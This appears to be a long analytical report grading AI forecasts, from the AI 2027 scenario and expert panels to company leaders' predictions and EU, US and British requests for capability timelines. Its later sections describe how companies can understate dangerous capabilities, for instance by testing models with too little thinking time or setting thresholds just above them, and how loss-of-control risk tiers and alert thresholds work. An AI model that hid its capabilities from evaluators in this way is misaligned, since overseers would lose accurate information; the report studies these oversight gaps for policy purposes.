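A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence over the rest of that year. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%.

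The calculation uses a multiplier for each numerical prediction, which is the predicted time divided by the actual time. If the scenario allows ten months for a gain that takes fifteen, the multiplier is 10/15, or 0.67. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. It reached that level by October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

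The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the multipliers. Grouping the predictions by category gives between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider less reliable. A single prediction's multiplier can also depend on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

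The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%, up from 65%, and explains that the group had stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was among the worst misses. In the scenario, models improved from 72% to 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Dropping a result like that raises the average, so some of the increase may not reflect faster AI progress.

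A forecaster can use a multiplier to adjust the dates of later events, which a plain "wrong" doesn't allow. An event 21 months into the scenario would take 28 months at 75% of the pace and 35 months at 60%. By this method, the project expects AI to take over coding in mid-2027 if the pace is 75%, and in early 2028 if it is 60%. The calculation assumes that the same multiplier applies to everything and will stay constant. The spread between revenue and valuation gives reason to doubt the first assumption, and Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt the second because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

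*AI 2027* also described the course of events its writers thought most likely. The dates in that scenario can differ from their median forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than the scenario's date. If events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, the scenario was about a third too fast, but that figure doesn't measure the error in its writers' own forecasts.

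### What a run of errors can prove

Errors that mostly point the same way are good news for forecasting, because people can correct for a bias. They can't correct for noise.

Someone who gives a 30% chance today but expects next year's evidence to raise it to 40% ought to say 40% now. A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable and average zero. AI forecasters' revisions have not fit this pattern. AI researchers moved their dates earlier between 2022 and 2023. When the expert panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 again after nine months, superforecasters who answered both times had moved up by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and experts by 0.20. The researchers' and the panel's revisions both went in the direction we would expect from Todd's scoring. The panel's shift was small, though, and of the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised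 their rating by more than a point while 11% lowered it by more than a point.

How confident should anyone be that the bias is real? The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament show the difficulty. The experts gave each result between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four had been unrelated, we could multiply the ratios, and someone who had trusted both groups equally would now trust the experts 65 times as much. But better language models lay behind all four. There is a standard formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth:

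effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the four questions count as 1.6 independent questions, and the 65 shrinks to about 5. Asking more questions would hardly help, because forty would count as just under two, and no number could count as more than two. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small, since the same few companies and methods drive most of the results.

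The record since 1965 covers perhaps three periods, and more would help. In the first, famous predictions were much too early. From 2016 to 2022, researchers were about right. In the present period, most people have expected slower progress than has occurred. Someone who adjusted their forecasts in each period based on the one before would have done badly both times.

A modest correction still seems justified to me. Forecasters who have lagged behind a trend for three years should at least move their forecasts onto it. Going beyond the trend seems riskier. Cotra's revised forecast was for time horizons over 100 hours, but METR's November figure was 27 hours. Moving the panel's dates earlier makes sense, but moving the dates in *AI 2027* earlier would worsen a forecast that was already too fast.

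Longer lists of predictions don't settle how well forecasters have done. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That rate can't be judged against a coin toss, because the predictions had many possible answers and came without probabilities. It might be excellent if the claims were bold, but would be poor if they were safe.

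There is also little sign that crowds are bad at forecasting in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

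### Slower outcomes

Forecasters have overestimated the pace of change outside the laboratory about as often as they have underestimated it. The AI Digest's respondents expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project's biggest numerical error was also in forecasting public attention. Its scenario also had China consolidating its AI companies by mid-2026, which the group believes has not happened.

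Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed, but its technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extrapolate the trend in computing power but have no such trend for what a parliament will do.

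Effects on jobs have been small, as most forecasters expected. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that find little change in overall employment, and one that finds a significant decline in hiring for entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Todd also expected most of the economy to continue much as normal for a while, and finds that it has. This forecast was correct but shows little skill, because always predicting no change would also have been correct.

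Forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI at work by the end of 2025, but they may have overestimated how fast that use would grow. The panel's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. For the end of 2025, Todd reports that most forecasters expected about 4% and the result was 5.7%. The panel had seen a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The economists who produced the starting figure later revised it to a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If 4.1% is right, use grew by only about 40%, and the forecasts for 2025 were too low because the starting figure was too low.

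Unlike other economic outcomes, AI revenue has grown faster than nearly all forecasters expected. The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey was almost half below the actual figure of $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised the median only to about $19 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Firms can evidently buy a lot of AI before it has a visible effect on employment figures.

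### Do AI forecasters do better?

If human forecasters keep making the same mistake, software might avoid it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

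In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no named system had done before. Cassi's tools break a question into parts, search for recent news, and combine forecasts from several models. Earlier in the year, the expert panel had predicted when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters, with medians of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The systems have only matched the superforecasters so far, but they did so early enough to make the later dates look doubtful.

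The comparison has a serious flaw, which the institute acknowledges. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems and the people have answered different questions, and their scores can be compared only after a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised this objection before the July result, along with others from superforecasters. They objected that many of the questions reward quick access to data more than judgment, and that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are reasonable.

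A tournament run by Metaculus avoids the worst of them because people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. This means the professionals gave the actual outcomes probabilities about 0.3% higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points, or about 22%. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

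AI systems are now about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that they are close. De Neufville had argued a year before that they couldn't compete, but has since begun working with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the open problem is how quickly this skill fades on less ordinary questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Much of what governments want to know about AI is conditional in the same way, because they want to know what would happen if they restricted chips or required a licence.

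None of these contests tests AI systems mainly on AI milestones, and a system that matches superforecasters may not forecast those milestones well. Assuming that things will stay much as they are usually works in geopolitics, but in 2022 that habit made superforecasters' AI forecasts less accurate. Bots can pick up the same habit. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time.

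## What AI companies know and what their leaders have predicted

AI companies ought to forecast AI better than anyone else because they see new models first and decide how to train the next ones. But their leaders are also speaking to investors, recruits and lawmakers, and predicting a bold date can help them with all three groups.

### What a company can see

Companies have several kinds of information that outsiders lack. The lead times in this table are rough estimates because companies publish few of the dates needed to calculate them precisely.

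| What the company can see | How far ahead it helps |
|---|---|
| Models it has not yet released | Weeks to a few months |
| Internal tests and indices | Months, while current methods last |
| Plans for larger training runs | Up to a year or so |
| Results from small training runs | One generation of models, perhaps two |
| Chips and power on order | One to three years |

AI companies get their firmest information from their unreleased models, but this puts them ahead of the public only briefly. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company saw early evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it released the model the following month.

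Small training runs support forecasts that reach further ahead but are less detailed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled measuring the benefits of extra compute when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. He and his colleagues forecast that the trend would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted what happened with programming. If time horizons double every seven months, a forecast that is off by a year or two is wrong by a factor of 3 to 11.

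AI companies have to arrange chips and power further ahead than anything else. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power. A company that has signed contracts for chips and power knows roughly how much compute it will have in two years, but not what its researchers will have learned to do with it.

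Internal data can also answer questions that outsiders can only guess at. In July, METR (2026) used the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's researchers. One version of the calculation gave a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but METR listed reasons why that could be too high. AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same job, or it may mostly speed up minor code that is worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Anthropic's records could at least partly resolve whether the estimate is too high.

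All this information helps a company forecast only the next generation or two of its models. The next model will mostly use methods that the company has already tried on a small scale. The one after that will use methods its researchers are still working on, and beyond that the company has to guess what will be discovered, as outsiders do. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he hoped to see early signs in "model five" of a danger that "model six" would pose, which would give one generation of warning. He added that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

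A company also has limited knowledge of its rivals. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote in September 2025 that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Ten months later he called Anthropic the leader in AI and admitted he had been "clearly wrong", as Zimmermann reports in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

AI company leaders have similar access to inside information but disagree about distant milestones, which suggests that the information doesn't help much in predicting them. In forecasts collected by Glenn Lockwood, Amodei expects superintelligence in 2026 or 2027, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expects AGI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035, and the chief executive of Baidu expects AGI to be more than ten years away. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but probably not all of it.

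### Does AI write 90% of the code?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether his forecast came true depends on whose code is counted.

The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. After the six months ended, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Those estimates depend on the accuracy of industry surveys, but the true share would have to be more than twice as high for the forecast to be correct.

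Amodei's forecast does better if one counts only Anthropic's code, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* did about seven months after he made it. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, put AI's share of merged code (code that goes into the company's shared codebase) at around 50%, although a minority of teams were near 90%. The forecast came true only on the most generous reading, which counts all code that was at all useful, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. On that reading, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

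Amodei gave a more favorable account. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In a later interview he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which is the version journalists reported, but he narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed him.

In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's own figure for May was that Claude had written "more than 80%" of merged code, but the two figures probably count different things. If Claude's share of merged code was still below 90% in May, 14 months after the forecast, then the milestone was taking at least three times as long as Amodei predicted, taking the middle of his range as his best guess.

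Redwood interprets the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. For merged code at Anthropic, the resulting Brier score is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. This is poor but not disgraceful, and most executives never make predictions precise enough to score.

### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) quotes his sentence as a reason for the US government to start planning.

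On a lenient reading, this came true within weeks. BGR reported that OpenAI had released its first agents, Operator and Deep Research, and companies could use them. By June, Altman was saying agents could do the same work as entry-level employees, according to Fortune (2025).

The part of Altman's forecast about companies' output was harder to meet. At the end of 2025, generative AI, including ordinary chatbots as well as agents, was assisting with only around 4% to 6% of American work hours. Some software firms had no doubt changed a lot, but most companies hadn't. Read strictly, this part of the forecast was therefore wrong, unless Altman's "may" meant a probability of something like 30%, in which case this one outcome can't prove it wrong.

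### Goals that sound like predictions

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder described this as a roadmap, while The Information called it a "very specific prediction". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying of the intern, "we think it is plausible".

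The announcement was also good publicity for OpenAI, which needed a great deal of money. The company finished converting to a public benefit corporation the same day, as Bellan reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, mentions both the goal and the spending it was meant to justify.

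A forecast, a target and a promotional message can use the same words, but different standards apply to them. Forecasts fail if they are badly calibrated, and a message to investors succeeds if they invest. A manager might set a target that the team has only a 40% chance of meeting, because a tight date makes people work faster, and missing most such targets would not be a sign of bad judgment. Someone who reads such a target as a forecast will expect the milestone too early, even if the company was honest.

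On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. But over half the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

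Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. That's fair, but outside evidence makes the result believable. METR's November time horizon for public models was 27 hours, which is more than three working days, at least for tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI therefore probably met the goal on time by its own definition. Six months earlier, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* had expected a more capable system, which would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI's figures on code, agent use and task success don't show whether its intern does that.

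The outcome of the 2028 goal is not yet known, and descriptions of the goal differ. The Decoder's 2025 report describes a fully autonomous researcher that runs its own projects, while OpenAI's 2026 post describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". These could be very different systems, so a bet on March 2028 would need to specify which one counts.

Setting a target can also make it more likely to be met. AI Productivity, citing MIT Technology Review, says OpenAI reorganised its whole research operation around the intern. A well-funded target is therefore evidence that the milestone is coming. Reaching the milestone is also less informative, because a company can reach one goal by taking people and chips away from others. Some measures are easy to raise directly. For example, AI can easily produce a lot of code that hardly anyone needs, which raises the share of code written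 by AI without getting much more done.

Forecasts can also affect what rivals do. If a company believes that a competitor will have an automated researcher in two years, it has a reason to buy chips and hire people now, and its spending may bring the date forward for everybody. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first model for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. That decision was about a product, and a prediction would presumably provoke rivals less. Nobody can observe what rivals would have done if a leader had kept quiet, so the size of the effect is unknown.

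### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is the most consequential of these predictions, and the company has worded it in several ways. "Powerful AI" means a system that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. The submission of 6 March 2025 says it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's web summary of the same document cites Amodei's essay but makes a firmer prediction, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

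Four days after the submission, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that powerful AI was two, three or maybe four years away, and that he was 70% or 80% confident. Two years from then is March 2027, so early 2027 was the start of his range, which is hard to reconcile with the company expecting powerful AI by then. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was perhaps one to two years away, and possibly considerably further.

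The prediction can be proved wrong as worded on the website, but not as worded in the submission, which gives only the earliest date. Redwood Research proposes calling it false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs. In late 2025, Redwood gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

Redwood also worked out what progress to expect along the way if Anthropic was right. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks inside the company that take a person a day, and by June at tasks that take two weeks. By December it would do practically all research engineering. To compare METR's results with this path, Redwood suggests halving them, because real work inside a company is harder for AI than METR's tasks. Half of November's 27 hours is less than two working days, only a little past the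 March checkpoint. Public models were therefore more than half a year behind the pace required for Anthropic's prediction to come true.

Other evidence looks better for Anthropic. The average speed-up in its loose, informal staff polls was about 12-fold, whereas Redwood's path had research engineers only five times faster by September. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as good as most prizewinning work, but the definition covers most disciplines. The prediction has a few months left and looks likely to fail on the firmer wording.

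Anthropic also used the prediction to make a case to lawmakers. It asked the government to help build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, speed up permits, tighten chip export controls and use AI throughout the civil service. Several of these measures would benefit Anthropic commercially, and all of them seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. Anthropic also asked for stronger government testing of models like its own, which a company interested only in sales might not request.

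Musk's latest prediction is also unresolved. On 10 November 2026, he said that his company's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That puts the deadline at about 10 February 2027. Musk didn't name a test, so if Grok 5 won on one benchmark and lost on another, both sides would claim to be right.

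Musk had been bolder in September. According to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he suggested that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available, and when someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be the one to reach it. When he made his two November predictions, he probably knew more about Grok 4.8 than about Grok 5. Grok 4.8 had been due to finish training in September, so he could probably see by November how good it was, while Grok 5 was a generation further away.

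### How much of it is hype?

It is easy to argue that AI company leaders' predictions are hype, because leaders profit when people believe AI is advancing fast, and their wrong predictions tend to overestimate the speed of progress. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled three predictions by company leaders and marked all three as missed: Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

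The ledger's scoring is harsh, however. It covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average, and ignores probabilities. Its only hit is Yudkowsky's bet on Olympiad gold, which he had thought more likely to fail than succeed. It also scores a prediction that came true a few months late the same as one that was wrong by decades.

Leaders look much better when forecasts are judged by the size of their errors. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic overall, while nearly everyone else predicted slower progress than occurred. Amodei's forecast about code was off by perhaps a year, whereas the AI researchers who expected a Millennium problem to take about 30 years were off by about 28. An official who dismissed the leaders as salesmen and listened only to disinterested forecasters would have been less well prepared.

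The leaders' record doesn't prove that they had special insight. The people who founded AI companies were those who expected AI to advance quickly, and the ones who were right ended up running the largest companies. If progress had stalled in 2022, few people would be checking their predictions. Their record looks good partly because this process selected optimists during a period of fast progress, and it would look much worse after a slowdown.

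A small error doesn't rule out hype either, because a leader can exaggerate a trend that is already steep and still be nearly right. A better test is how leaders respond after a predicted date passes. Redwood was less troubled by Amodei's forecast than by his calling it "absolutely true" afterwards, and it worries that Anthropic will be slow to admit a miss on powerful AI. If that worry is justified, outsiders should trust measured results that the company publishes with a definition much more than its chief executive's claims in interviews.

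### Reasons to understate

Companies can also have an incentive to understate dangerous capabilities. A company may want customers to think its model is brilliant but regulators to think it is harmless. Admitting to a dangerous capability can bring restrictions, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have experienced.

After OpenAI saw the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August, it allowed staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-type models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Most of it moved to other models, so the total barely changed, but the restriction disrupted work on Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch.

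In a more public case, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on them. Officials were worried about reports that suspected Chinese hackers had got into Mythos. Zimmermann reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the technology. Other companies could see that having a model the government considers dangerous might hurt their business.

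Disclosure rules could strengthen this incentive. In its 2025 response, METR urged the government to measure how far AI companies have automated their research, and to consider requiring reports on large training runs and outside oversight of safety plans. Those measures would give officials better information, but they would also give companies a reason to describe their progress as just below any level that triggers new duties. Anthropic's public statement in August shows that a company could do this without saying anything false. It said the speed-up was not yet twofold, when its private estimate was only just below two.

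A company can understate what its models can do without lying, by testing a model with too little thinking time, skipping a difficult test, or defining the threshold so that the model falls just short. Some dangerous capabilities would then go unnoticed even inside the company, and METR warned that the later a developer learns of a dangerous capability, the longer that capability may remain unsecured.

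OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced dangerous abilities in their own models, so companies don't always hide them. But such announcements can also serve as advertising, and any abilities that companies successfully hid would not be in the public record. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Musk's admission that Grok 4.8 would trail a rival is therefore more credible than his hopes for Grok 5. A company's assurance that its model is just below a threshold that would trigger burdensome requirements should be checked independently.

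## Governments asking companies for estimates

Governments can ask AI companies for forecasts instead of relying on what the companies choose to announce. The European Union already does this through a voluntary code that most of the leading American developers have signed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it get a simpler way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek is on the list.

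### What the Code asks for

The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Each must write a framework for managing "systemic risks", which are risks of harm on a very large scale. Every framework must cover four such risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must set systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability or risk. At least one tier must be higher than the company's model has reached.

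*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks companies in Measure 1.1(2)(c) for "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" that goes beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". A company must give a separate estimate for each risk that it has divided into tiers. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

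The measure is about having a model, so one that the company has trained but not released should count. "Reasonably foresee" requires less than certainty, but a company can't ignore evidence it already has. If small training runs suggest that its next model will pass a tier in the spring, the company would struggle to justify leaving this out of its estimate or to plead ignorance. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to extrapolate current research trends when they identify risks, and to use "best efforts" to gather information for their timelines from models already in use.

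However, the phrase doesn't specify a probability. One company might report the date by which it is 50% likely to have crossed the tier, and another the date by which it is 10% likely. If both believe they have a constant 20% chance of crossing in any year, the first date is about three years away and the second is less than six months away. Two companies with identical beliefs could therefore follow the wording and still submit dates more than two and a half years apart.

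METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, avoids this problem. For each risk, it has blanks for dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

Each company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The company then reassesses the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is out of date. An estimate could therefore be almost a year old before anyone has to look at it again, and time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year.

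Companies must also submit a report on each new model, with a general description of how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how later models' abilities may differ. This description could help the AI Office check a timeline, but companies don't have to include dates or probabilities.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework the company wrote under the Code. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but gives no dates or probabilities for them. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory.

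Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, contains no estimates of when the company's models will reach its higher levels. Google doesn't present this document as its submission to the AI Office, which may have a different version. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) lists the contents of a framework that the company also uses for "other regulatory requirements". The list covers risks, tiers, safeguards, model protection and incident handling, but not timing.

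Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the AI Office has received careful estimates, vague ones or none. The companies may have good reasons to keep dates private, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking the forecasts later.

Google's public framework uses "alert thresholds", set slightly below dangerous levels of capability, instead of dates. When a model crosses one, Google takes this as a sign that a model could reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, and prepares a response. Google can also move the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up.

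An alert threshold has the advantage of depending on a measured ability instead of a prediction, but it may give little warning. If the dangerous level were a time horizon of eight hours and the alert threshold were four, the gap would be one doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the current pace. A single new model could cross both levels, since Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the previous record.

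Even if companies published their estimates, comparing them would be hard because each company defines its own tiers. The table shows three definitions of a dangerous level of hacking ability.

| Framework | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
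| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| METR's example | Succeed half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours |

Only METR's definition gives a success rate and a task length. The other two leave a judge to decide what counts as "many" systems or "severe" harm, although OpenAI describes its own tiers as measurable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the Code's categories of risk, but even when companies use the same categories, a 30% chance of crossing one company's cyber tier can't be compared with a 30% chance of crossing another's.

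Companies also sometimes decide that a model has reached a tier because they can't prove that it hasn't. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", and METR notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took a similar approach to biological risk in 2025. This is a sensible safety policy, but it complicates forecasting. A company might place a model in a tier only because the tests used to rule out danger have become too easy, so it would have to predict how cautious it will be as well as what the model will be able to do.

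### The questionnaire proposal

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. On 27 March 2026 the taskforce considered a twice-yearly questionnaire for companies on these forecasts. The answers would be pooled and anonymised. Signatories asked how often they would have to respond and how the questionnaire would relate to compliance with the Code.

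Even estimates given twice a year could be badly outdated by the time the next ones are due. But a company that had to justify its probabilities every month might start copying the previous month's answer. A reasonable compromise would be two full questionnaires a year, with an extra update whenever a company starts a much larger training run or gets a surprising test result.

Deciding whether the estimates should count towards compliance is harder. Companies will take the questions seriously if the answers count, but their lawyers will prefer answers that are difficult to criticise. If the answers don't count, companies can be more open, but they can also leave the work to someone junior.

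The taskforce met again on 17 July. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, reports no decision on the questionnaire, and the European Commission's page on the Code doesn't mention one. The questionnaire therefore still appears to be a proposal. The AI Office did explain in July how companies could learn about risks by analysing how people use their models. Under the Code, such monitoring is also meant to inform the timeline estimates.

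### Requests in the United States and Britain

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on very large training runs (more than 10²⁶ operations). The reports would have covered runs under way and those planned for the next six months. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

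Under the American proposal, companies would have reported their plans for compute, which they can do quite precisely, and the government would have had to work out what the resulting models could do. The EU asks directly about models' abilities, which are more useful to know but much harder to estimate. The two approaches would work well together, because officials could check whether a company that forecast slow progress was also planning a training run ten times larger than its last.

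American officials now focus on models that already exist. In May 2026 the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also renegotiated similar agreements it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June a presidential order created a 30-day window in which security agencies could examine the models most capable of hacking. Companies take part by choice, and the government can't use the order to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

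In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests missed, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

The White House also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

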